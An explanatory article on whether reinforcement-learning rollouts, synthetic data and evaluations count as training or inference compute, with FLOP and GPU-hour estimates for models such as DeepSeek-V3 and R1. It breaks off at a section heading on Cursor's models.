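# Counting Reinforcement Learning Rollouts, Synthetic Data and Evaluations as Training or Inference Compute

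## What do "training" and "inference" mean, and when did the difference become unclear?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good, then run it to answer questions, write code or do other work for customers. Engineers call running a model *inference*. Both training and inference take enormous amounts of arithmetic, or *compute*, which researchers and lawmakers usually count separately for each. Training compute roughly indicates how capable a model is, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended it as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Inference compute depends mostly on how many people use the model and for what.

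The distinction between training and inference has become hard to apply since about 2024, because developers now run models to train them. Typically, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating these attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer. Whether it counts as training or inference depends on which of at least three senses of the words is meant.

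### What a token costs

Software first splits text into *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by large tables of stored numbers. These stored numbers are the model's *parameters*, or *weights*, and training means changing them. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Running through all the layers once is called a *forward pass*.

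Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, so a FLOP count measures the size of a job, not its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

In a forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These are two operations per weight, so running a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this estimate, along with about 6N FLOP per token for training.

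The difference of 4N is the *backward pass*. During training the model predicts the next token of a text whose continuation the developer already has, a formula measures the error, and the software works back through the layers to find out how each weight contributed to it. At every layer it needs two results. One is how the error would change if the layer's weights changed, which determines the adjustment to those weights. The other is how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains the doubled cost of the backward pass in this way, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it from the matrix algebra: each result takes a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. Two such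 multiplications cost 4N, and the forward pass brings the total to 6N. For D tokens, then:

- running the model: about 2 × N × D FLOP
- training the model: about 6 × N × D FLOP

N here means *active* parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens of *pre-training*, the first large stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The estimate is therefore 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12), or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would inflate it more than thirtyfold. Running the model over the same tokens without training it would take a third as much compute, about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

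The formula omits some computation. Models also compare each token with the ones before it, a step called attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model calculates that attention takes more training compute than everything else once a text is longer than eight times the model's width (the length of the list that represents one token), or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass, and the factor of 6 omits this extra arithmetic. These omissions matter little when comparing models whose compute differs tenfold, but they can matter near a legal threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 3% below the 10^25 at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and that figure excludes all compute used after pre-training.

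### Why FLOP and GPU-hours disagree

Companies rent or own chips by the hour, however much the chips get done in it. A *GPU-hour* is one chip occupied for one hour, and *utilisation* is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. The two units are related by

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600).

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both the training inputs and the GPU time for an earlier DeepSeek model. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, so each chip averaged roughly 340 trillion FLOP per second. The H800 is a variant of the H100, and *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) puts the H100's peak at 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and double that with 8-bit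 ones. DeepSeek trained in a mixture of precisions that included 8-bit. If the H800 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, the training run reached about a third of the 16-bit peak or a sixth of the 8-bit peak, so a utilisation figure means little without a stated precision.

Pre-training uses chips efficiently because the whole text is available from the start. Gschwind explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that the chip works on all the tokens of a passage in parallel and shares the computation among them. The same holds when a model reads a user's prompt, but not when it writes, because each new token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, and it does only two operations with each weight.

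*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts numbers on the waste. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. An A100 that reads 2 terabytes per second needs about 70 milliseconds to go through them, whereas the arithmetic for one token would take it less than half a millisecond. The chip produces some 14 tokens a second and uses 0.6% of its arithmetic capacity. (The case is idealised; a model of that size would not fit in one A100's memory.)

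The remedy is batching: the chip reads the weights once and uses them to advance many separate texts by one token each. Erdil's simplest model takes the time for such a step to be the larger of two quantities, the time to read the weights and the time to do the arithmetic:

time per step = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the memory bandwidth, b is the number of texts in the batch and C is the chip's arithmetic speed. As long as reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, adding texts to the batch takes almost no extra time. The two times are equal when b = p × C / (2 × B), which is about 300 texts for an H100 with 16-bit weights.

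Real services often fall short of that. The same formula gives a batch of 156 for an A100, but in the example in *Optimus* (2026), a paper on serving systems, the chip did not approach saturation until the batch reached about 512. Services can rarely sustain that much traffic. Long texts make saturation harder to reach because the chip must also read a separate store of intermediate results for each text. Mixtures of experts also make it harder because the tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chip ends up reading most of the model while computing with only a small part of it for each token.

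Measuring in GPU-hours instead of FLOP can change which of two jobs looks bigger. A job that needs a third as many FLOP as another but runs at a tenth of the utilisation takes more than three times as many GPU-hours. FLOP is the better unit for relating a model's training to its capabilities, because the published scaling laws use it. GPU-hours track cost more closely, and DeepSeek priced its V3 run at $5.6 million by counting each GPU-hour as $2.

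### Three senses of the distinction

Engineers tend to classify compute by operation. Work that includes a backward pass is training, and work that uses only forward passes is inference. Gschwind's remark that inference is, computationally, a subset of training reflects this usage. The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions and fits the factors of 2 and 6 exactly.

Sorting compute by purpose means classifying it by how its output will be used. If the output will help change some model's weights, producing it counts as training, even if the chip that produced it never ran a backward pass. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses this sense to separate inference-at-deployment from inference-during-training. Ord expects rapid growth of inference at deployment to derail regulation based on training compute, while growth of inference during training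 could do anything from reviving the scaling of pre-training to letting models improve themselves in repeated rounds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses a broader category, "development", which includes curating data, building the software around a model and testing the result. Testing by itself changes no weights, so this category goes beyond training as defined strictly by purpose. The weakness of sorting by purpose is that the purpose may not be settled when the chips do the work, since a developer can store a model's output and decide months later whether to train on it.

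The remaining sense is an accounting one, which separates compute charged to the research budget from compute that is a cost of serving customers. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that every lab used to separate "product serving inference" from internal inference such as test runs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, describes the technical line between training and inference as often blurred but keeps an economic distinction, in which training makes models able to do more tasks, or the same tasks more cheaply, and inference puts them to work. The research budget covers more than any one training run. For example, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the earlier research and trial experiments for V3, which also count as research spending.

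### How the senses came apart

For a language model of around 2020, it hardly mattered which sense of "training" or "inference" one used. The developer first pre-trained the model on text written by people, which involved backward passes, changed the weights and was paid for from the research budget. The developer then deployed the model, which involved only forward passes, left the weights fixed and had costs that could be set against customers' fees. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, calculates training compute in an appendix from only the number of training tokens and the number of active parameters, counting two operations per parameter for each token and multiplying by three to account for the backward pass.

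Game-playing systems were an earlier exception. The programs that mastered Go and chess learned largely by playing against themselves, so running the model produced their training data. These systems were specialised, though, and how to classify their compute was not a pressing question.

Language models acquired the same feature through *post-training*, the name for all training after pre-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers and goes on to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own output. In an early form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compared answers that the model had written, and training steered it towards the kind they preferred. The model wrote those answers in forward passes, but the quantities were small. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning compute at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, and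 at about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, and recommended leaving it out of the count. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours out of 2.788 million, less than 0.2%, so counting its forward passes as training or as inference made little difference to the totals.

That recommendation has become outdated. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes a chart in the announcement showing that o1's results on a difficult mathematics test improved with more compute for reinforcement learning and with more compute for each question. This gave developers a reason to scale up the stage of training in which models generate their own material. DeepSeek-V4's post-training consists of such stages. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to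 train separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match the experts on text that the single model had generated.

The table sorts five kinds of work by each of the three senses.

| Work | By operation | By purpose | By budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on human text | Training | Training | Training |
| Answering a customer with fixed weights, output not reused | Inference | Inference | Inference |
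| Writing attempts for reinforcement learning on research chips | Inference | Training | Training |
| Writing training data on idle customer-service chips | Inference | Training | Inference, if the serving budget bears the cost |
| Updating weights while answering a customer | Training | Training | Inference |

The last row describes test-time training, which *GATE* mentions. In this technique, a model adjusts its parameters to each new input before making a prediction. The row above it describes a practice already in commercial use. Patel and AJ know of at least one lab that makes synthetic data on its serving chips when demand is low. Such a lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour anyway, so the extra training data costs it almost nothing, and an accountant could properly record no training expense.

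## How much of a reinforcement learning run is spent generating samples?

Generating samples takes a quarter of the FLOP in a reinforcement learning run if every sample goes into one weight update, and more than three quarters if the developer trains on only a tenth of the samples. Its share of GPU-hours is usually higher, because generation has lower hardware utilisation than training. In most published measurements, generation takes between 50% and 90% of the running time.

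### One training step

Reinforcement learning repeats the same step many times. Each step starts with a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or bugs to fix. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several complete attempts at each task. Each attempt, or *rollout*, includes the model's reasoning and any exchange with tools. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) count B × G rollouts per step, for B tasks with G attempts at each. In *RLBoost*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, for a total of 1,024 rollouts of up to 14,000 tokens.

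Next, each rollout gets a score, or *reward*. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and for code it can run tests. When no program can judge the result, another language model often does.

The system then turns rewards into *advantages*, which determine how strongly each rollout affects the weights. The standard method among open-source developers, according to Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

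advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

The trainer now runs a forward and a backward pass over the rollouts. It changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. Finally, the system copies the new weights to the software that generates text, and the next step begins. Copying takes little time when the chips are close together. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning practice, measured 0.019 seconds for 27 gigabytes, less than 0.2% of a step.

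If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group uses its full share of generation compute but contributes nothing to the update. This happens when a task is far too easy or far too hard, and it can be common. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt.

### The share in FLOP

The share follows from the costs of 2N FLOP per generated token and 6N per trained token. Let T be the number of generated tokens and f the fraction of them that goes into one update. Generation then costs 2NT and the update 6NfT, and N and T cancel:

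generation share = 2 / (2 + 6f)

Generating samples takes 25% of the run at f = 1, 40% at f = 0.5 and 77% at f = 0.1. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the same accounting to compare training methods at equal compute.

Several common practices push f below 1. Many developers drop groups in which every rollout got the same reward. Many also launch more rollouts than they need and keep the first to finish. In a run with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they started. If the discarded rollouts had averaged as many tokens as the rest, f would have been 0.4 and the generation share 45%. Some systems keep sampling until they have enough groups with mixed results. Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a model this way in *ROSE*, and the number of rollouts in a step reached 5.7 times the batch size. Training on only one batch's worth of those rollouts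 gives a generation share of about 65% for that step.

Token counts from a complete run are rarer. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks and logged 2.49 billion tokens in generation and 0.108 billion in updates, so f was about 0.04 and generation used 89% of the FLOP. The token counts show how low f can be in practice, but the 89% doesn't test the formula because it was calculated with the same 2-and-6 arithmetic.

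Dropping uninformative groups explains only a small part of this gap. It left between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch, so it reduced the count by at most a factor of 2.5, while the two token counts differ by a factor of 23. Much of the rest probably comes from tokens that the model read, which the larger count includes along with those it wrote. In a long exchange with a customer or a tool, the software may pass the growing transcript through the model again at every turn. In two similar workloads in *ROSE*, tokens that the model read made up 77% and 86% of the total.

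Inference software can store intermediate results for the earlier part of a transcript and reuse them instead of computing them again. A token count that includes the reused part then overstates the FLOP. So two developers with identical runs could report quite different generation shares, depending on whether they count those tokens.

Some methods instead raise f above 1. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) keeps old rollouts and trains on them again. Here f is the average number of updates per generated token, and at four updates the generation share drops to about 8%.

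### How many rollouts per prompt

The size of the groups largely determines how much text a run generates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for the best size in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and defined the sampling budget as

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. For a fixed budget, more rollouts per problem leave room for fewer updates or fewer problems.

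Small groups improved the model quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups continued to bring gains, so the best n grew with the budget. With 32 easier problems per batch, it stopped growing at 512 rollouts per problem, although Cheng and colleagues tried as many as 2,048. On hard problems it stopped growing earlier. Large groups made the model more reliable at what it could already do on easy problems, and turned up rare successes on hard ones. The point at which growth stops depends on the model and the problem set, so the 512 figure can't be used to predict what a frontier developer would choose.

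Larger groups don't raise the generation share by themselves. If every rollout goes into an update, generation and updates grow together and the share stays at 25%. On hard problems, larger groups can lower the share because fewer of them end without a single success. If the model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, every attempt fails in 88% of groups of 8, 37% of groups of 64, and almost no groups of 512. Total compute still rises steeply with group size, and so does the number of FLOP whose classification is disputed.

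### What the formula leaves out

Many training recipes include further forward passes. A *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, processes every rollout so that the trainer can penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting point. *sGPO* (2026) counts the compute per token as 2N for generation, 2N for the reference model and 6N for the update, 10N in total. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the same total, or 12N if the software makes a separate pass to compute each token's probability under the version of the model that generated it.

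At 12N, generating the samples accounts for a sixth of the FLOP, while all forward-only passes together account for half. Two developers could therefore report 17% and 50% for the same run if one counts "generation" and the other counts "inference".

Model-based graders also add forward passes. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge to grade a 14-billion-parameter model. If such a judge processes each rollout once, it adds about N FLOP per token, and the forward-only share of a simple run rises from 25% to 33%. Wu and colleagues describe the overhead of auxiliary models as generally insignificant. That is roughly right for running time, because chips process finished text efficiently. In *RollPacker*, grading and reference passes together typically took less than 15% of the time. The claim is harder to defend for FLOP, because a full-size reference model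 uses as many FLOP as the sampling.

Attention makes long rollouts use more compute than the formula implies. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) accounts for this with a term that grows with the ratio of text length to model width. The term increases the compute for both generation and updates, so it changes the total more than generation's share. But if a system discards its longest rollouts, as oversampling tends to do, the formula understates generation's share.

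Published totals sometimes leave out generation. The open-source training framework veRL reports chip utilisation only for the update step, and *Planner-R1* (2025) reconstructs its training FLOP from that figure. The paper states that the result excludes rollouts and reference passes, which account for 40% of the compute under the 10N itemisation.

Training can also be done without a backward pass. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that makes slightly altered copies of the weights, scores the text each copy writes, and moves the weights towards the better copies. Its only compute is the 2N FLOP needed to generate each token. The evolution-strategies runs generated 90,000 rollouts and the GRPO runs 19,200, but GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOP. Classifying compute by operation would make the entire evolution-strategies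 run inference, even though its only product is a new set of weights.

### From FLOP to chip time

To convert the shares to GPU-hours, divide each cost by the utilisation that the chips achieve on it. With utilisation u_g in generation and u_t in updates,

share of GPU-hours = (2 / u_g) / (2 / u_g + 6f / u_t)

Suppose chips reach 5% of their peak speed in generation and 40% in updates. These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary with the model, the hardware and the length of the text. With f = 1, generation takes 2 / 0.05 = 40 units of time and the update takes 6 / 0.40 = 15, so generation accounts for 73% of the GPU-hours but 25% of the FLOP. With f = 0.1, generation accounts for 96% of the GPU-hours.

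Measurements of real systems give similar numbers, though the highest figure is less well supported. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts rollouts at over 90% of running time, but takes that figure from an earlier paper. Wu and colleagues also cite "up to 90%" from other work, but their own measurements reach 73%. The table gives the set-ups. The Qwen models are all from Alibaba, and the MI300 is a chip from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia.

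| Source | Model | Chips | Response limit (tokens) | Rollout share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, *APRIL* | Qwen3-4B and 8B | 8 MI300 or 8 H100 | 16,000 | Over 90% (cited, not measured on this set-up) |
| Gao and colleagues, *RollPacker* | Qwen2.5-14B | 32 H800 | 16,000 | 66–72% |
| Wu and colleagues, *RLBoost* | Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B | 8 H100, or 16 for the 32B model | 14,000 | Up to 73% |
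| Gao and colleagues, *ROSE* | Qwen3-8B and 32B, on multi-turn tasks | 16 H800 | 32,000 | 86.9% (8B), 70.5% (32B) |

Other papers report lower figures. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with long reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four older Nvidia A40 chips, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) found 58% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B. *What Broke & Why* states that updates in practice take about as long as rollouts. Longer responses seem to explain part of the spread, but the experiments also differ in model, task and software, so no single percentage describes reinforcement learning in general. The experiments are also all much smaller than a frontier developer's runs.

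The *RollPacker* figures allow a rough check on the illustrative utilisations. On maths problems, rollouts took 72% of the time and training took 23%. If each rollout was used in one update, training did three times as much arithmetic as the rollouts in about a third of the time, so the chips worked about nine times as fast during training as during rollouts, compared with the ratio of eight assumed in the illustration.

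When generation and training take turns on the same chips, generation's share of the time is also its share of the GPU-hours, but this doesn't hold when they use separate chips. *PEARL* (2026) reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the time for Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training. If the two stages took turns, generation used about 95% of the GPU-hours, not counting idle chips.

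### Slow outliers

Utilisation is low partly because weights are slow to read and partly because rollouts vary greatly in length. In *synchronous* training, the update waits until the last rollout in the batch is complete. In *RollPacker*, three quarters of the responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to the limit of 16,000. *EfficientRollout* timed one step with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the requests finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123, so the system spent three quarters of the rollout stage on the final 1% of requests.

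Chips that finish generating early sit idle, while those still generating work on ever smaller batches, which lowers their utilisation. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in four set-ups. Idle waiting took 13% to 30% of GPU-hours, and small batches wasted another 2.5% to 10%. The idle hours involve neither generation nor training, so a counting rule based on GPU-hours has to specify how to classify them. Measurements of stage times, like those in the table, count them as part of rollouts.

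Engineers have found several ways to reduce the wait, and each affects the count differently. *APRIL* requests 512 rollouts when it needs 256, stops once 256 are complete, and saves the unfinished ones to resume in the next step. This raised generation speed by 8% to 44% and discarded little text. *RollPacker* aborts slow prompts and reruns them later, in occasional rounds reserved for long answers. It trained at least twice as fast as veRL, but it spends compute generating the aborted text, which is never used in an update. *TIDE* moves the last rollouts onto fewer chips and lets the freed chips start on the update, for a gain of up to 36%. Those chips therefore switch from generation to training in the middle of a step.

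### Asynchronous training and stale samples

Developers can also remove the wait with *asynchronous* training, in which one pool of chips generates samples continuously while another updates the weights. The generators receive new weights as they work. Engineers call using separate pools *disaggregation*. *Prorsa* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Microsoft AI and the team behind GLM-5, a large Chinese model, among the developers that generate rollouts asynchronously. The technical report *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a similar system that uses separate pools, does some oversampling and resumes interrupted rollouts.

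The drawback of asynchronous training is that some samples come from an outdated model. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, define the *staleness* of a rollout as the number of weight updates between its first token and its use in training. The basic update rule assumes that rollouts show how the current model behaves, so training on an old one may correct mistakes that the model no longer makes. Algorithms compensate by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that wrote it. This weighting becomes less reliable as the two versions diverge.

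Researchers have not settled how much staleness is harmful. The *RollPacker* paper reports that many practitioners avoid asynchronous training for fear of losing accuracy. In *APRIL*, about 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from rollouts begun under earlier weights, and the final accuracy was the same or slightly better. Chen and colleagues consider asynchronous methods essential at scale, provided that the system rejects samples beyond a set age, which they set at 16 updates.

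Dong and colleagues derived a formula for average staleness. When generation is slower than training, it is

staleness ≈ C × m / B + ρ

Here C is the number of rollouts in progress at once, B is the number of rollouts per update, m is the length of the longest rollout in a group relative to the average, and ρ is the speed of generation relative to training. With C = 120, B = 240, m = 1.42 and ρ = 0.63, the formula predicts 1.34, and the value measured in a real run with Qwen3-8B was 1.26. When B was only 60, the measured value was 3.03.

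Staleness affects the compute count through two of these variables. If the system rejects samples for being too old, f falls and generation takes a larger share of the FLOP. If the developer avoids this by giving generation fewer chips, the trainer has to wait for samples. Dong and colleagues recommend erring towards making the trainer wait, since that usually does less harm than a surplus of old samples.

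The trainer's waiting time can make GPU-hours misleading. In the Qwen3-235B run, Chen and colleagues used 192 H200s for generation and 64 for training, so generation accounted for 75% of the GPU-hours. In a run with GLM-5, they used 128 for each, so generation accounted for 50%. But the trainer spent 30% of the first run waiting for samples and 74% of the second. If we exclude this waiting and assume that the generators never paused, generation's share is about 80% in both runs, so the difference between 75% and 50% came from idle training GPUs.

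Separating the pools also saves less time than some engineers believe. *What Broke & Why* estimates a saving of 25% to 50% per step, well below the three- to fivefold speedup of folklore. The estimate combines timings of the separate components and doesn't come from a full run. Still, overlapping two tasks can at most halve the total time, and only if they take equally long.

### Rollouts on other people's chips

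Rollouts are independent of one another, so they can run on scattered machines that may disappear at any moment, whereas the chips that update weights must constantly exchange data over fast connections. *RLBoost* keeps training on a reserved cluster and sends part of the generation to spare cloud machines, which the provider rents out cheaply and can take back without notice. If a machine disappears, another continues from the last token received. Wu and colleagues put the price at $83.79 an hour for eight reserved H100s and $5.32 for two spare ones, or about $10.50 and $2.70 per chip. Training ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the reserved cluster alone, and each dollar bought 28% to 49% more training. Generation on spare chips makes up a much smaller share of a run's cost than of its GPU-hours.

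*CTRL* (2026) runs the generating and training software on the same GPUs at the same time. On four H100s, this kept the chips active 96% of the time, compared with 83% when two chips generated samples and the other two trained. Because each chip does both jobs at once, an hour of its time can't be counted entirely as training or entirely as inference.

*ROSE* extends the sharing to chips that serve customers, which have spare capacity outside peak times. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of production traffic on eight H800s, the chips averaged 18.9% compute utilisation. *ROSE* keeps two models on each serving chip, one for customers and one in training. Customers' requests take priority, while rollouts use the remaining capacity and release memory when traffic jumps. After each update the system sends only the weights that changed, typically around 1% of the total, so refreshing even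 a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 21 seconds over a fast link between data centres.

In tests with 16 to 64 serving chips, *ROSE* raised average training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times while keeping customer response times within their targets. Much of the gain comes from additional hardware, because the comparison systems had no access to the serving chips. But the serving budget already covers that hardware, as it does for synthetic data made on idle serving chips. Rollouts also resemble customer traffic in that the teams responsible for rollouts and for serving often develop a shared inference engine, as Gao and colleagues note.

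The overlap between training and inference has reached commercial products. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026) describes a platform at the Chinese company Ant Group that sells rollout generation alongside online inference and batch jobs. When an online service has no traffic, the platform moves its model to ordinary memory so that another job can use the GPUs. A week of records from 1,100 chips suggests that other jobs could use at most about 38% of the GPU-time, or less than 8% if restarting a model takes four minutes instead of a few seconds. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested the rollout product from end to end. If it works as designed, the seller will record an hour of chip time as inference and the buyer will record the same hour as training.

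## How large is reinforcement learning next to pre-training?

For DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented reasoning model of early 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. The share has grown since. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was spending more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training, and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had shown a chart in which the two stages were roughly equal.

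The classification of rollouts matters more when reinforcement learning is larger relative to pre-training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as many FLOP as pre-training, counting rollouts as inference instead of training barely changes a developer's totals. If the two stages use the same number of FLOP, rollouts make up an eighth of the combined total when every sample is used in one update, and almost two fifths when only a tenth of the samples are.

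### DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of V3 and published GPU-hours for both, on the same type of chip. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training a first model, R1-Zero, took 198 hours on 512 H800s, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating example answers for fine-tuning took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

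R1-Zero's run came to 3.8% of the 2.664 million GPU-hours used to pre-train V3, and all three items together came to 5.5%. These totals should cover everything the chips did, including rollouts. They exclude preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s.

R1-Zero's share was probably lower in FLOP than in GPU-hours. With the illustrative utilisations used earlier (5% in generation, 40% in updates), a reinforcement learning run averages about 15% utilisation, a little over a third of what the same chips would reach in pre-training. R1-Zero's 3.8% of GPU-hours would then be about 1.4% of the FLOP. Generation would account for a quarter of that 1.4% if DeepSeek used each sample once, as it did in a related run on a 32-billion-parameter model.

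An earlier outside estimate was much higher. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), Josh You cites a calculation by Erdil that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20% of V3's pre-training compute, at a cost of about $1 million. The calculation assumes 2 trillion generated tokens, and the total matches 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, so it seems to include both rollouts and updates. But performing that many FLOP in the 142,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for its two runs would have required each chip to run about three and a half times as fast as in V3's pre-training, so the estimate is probably too high by at least that factor.

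A year after V3, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. V3's share was under 0.2%, not counting the training of an R1 model that V3 also learned from. "Cost" could mean dollars, GPU-hours or FLOP, and it is unclear whether the 10% includes rollouts. The figure covers all post-training, so the share for reinforcement learning alone may be smaller. Even with the larger post-training budget, V3.2 has narrower world knowledge than leading closed models, which the paper attributes to fewer total training FLOP.

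### Other early reasoning models

Two other developers published enough for Epoch AI to estimate their reinforcement learning compute. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the reinforcement learning stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model it derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI guessed that utilisation was 30% and arrived at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta spent on pre-training the original model. At 5% to 20% utilisation, the range that Epoch AI assumed for reinforcement learning a year later, the stage would have used between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

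You's estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning starts from the number of samples. The run had 90 updates, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 460 million tokens. Multiplying this by 14 billion parameters and by 6 gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pre-training compute. The factor of 6 covers only the updates, and including generation would raise the total by a third. The article's estimates for R1 and Phi-4 therefore appear to follow different counting conventions, though the difference here is far too small to affect the conclusion.

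Nvidia first trained its model on worked solutions from another reasoning model, R1, and Microsoft did the same with OpenAI's o3-mini. This may have reduced the amount of reinforcement learning the two models needed, so neither shows how much it takes to advance beyond the best existing models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He said that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to scale it up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He did not make clear whether the two small sums referred to any actual model.

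### Charts from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has given a growth rate but no amount. In a livestream, it plotted o3's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, against training compute, and the final o3 had used ten times as much as o1. The presenters didn't say what kinds of training the compute figures included. You concluded that they almost certainly covered reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little training in total could hardly have solved any of the problems.

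The tenfold increase came within four months. Josh You calculated that at this pace reinforcement learning compute would catch up with total training compute in about a year, and after that could grow only as fast as the total, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

xAI suggested in July 2025 that it had already arrived there. Its launch video for Grok 4 included a chart with pre-training compute in one colour and reinforcement learning compute in another, and Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), took it to mean that the two had become about equal. Ord describes the bars only as compute, which could be FLOP or GPU-hours.

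The unit makes a large difference at this scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, converts FLOP into dollars by assuming that chips reach 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it uses 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the middle of each range, a developer that spent the same sum on both stages would do two to seven times as many FLOP in pre-training as in reinforcement learning. If xAI's bars show GPU-hours, reinforcement learning may have been only an eighth to a third of Grok 4's training FLOP.

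### Cursor's models in 2026

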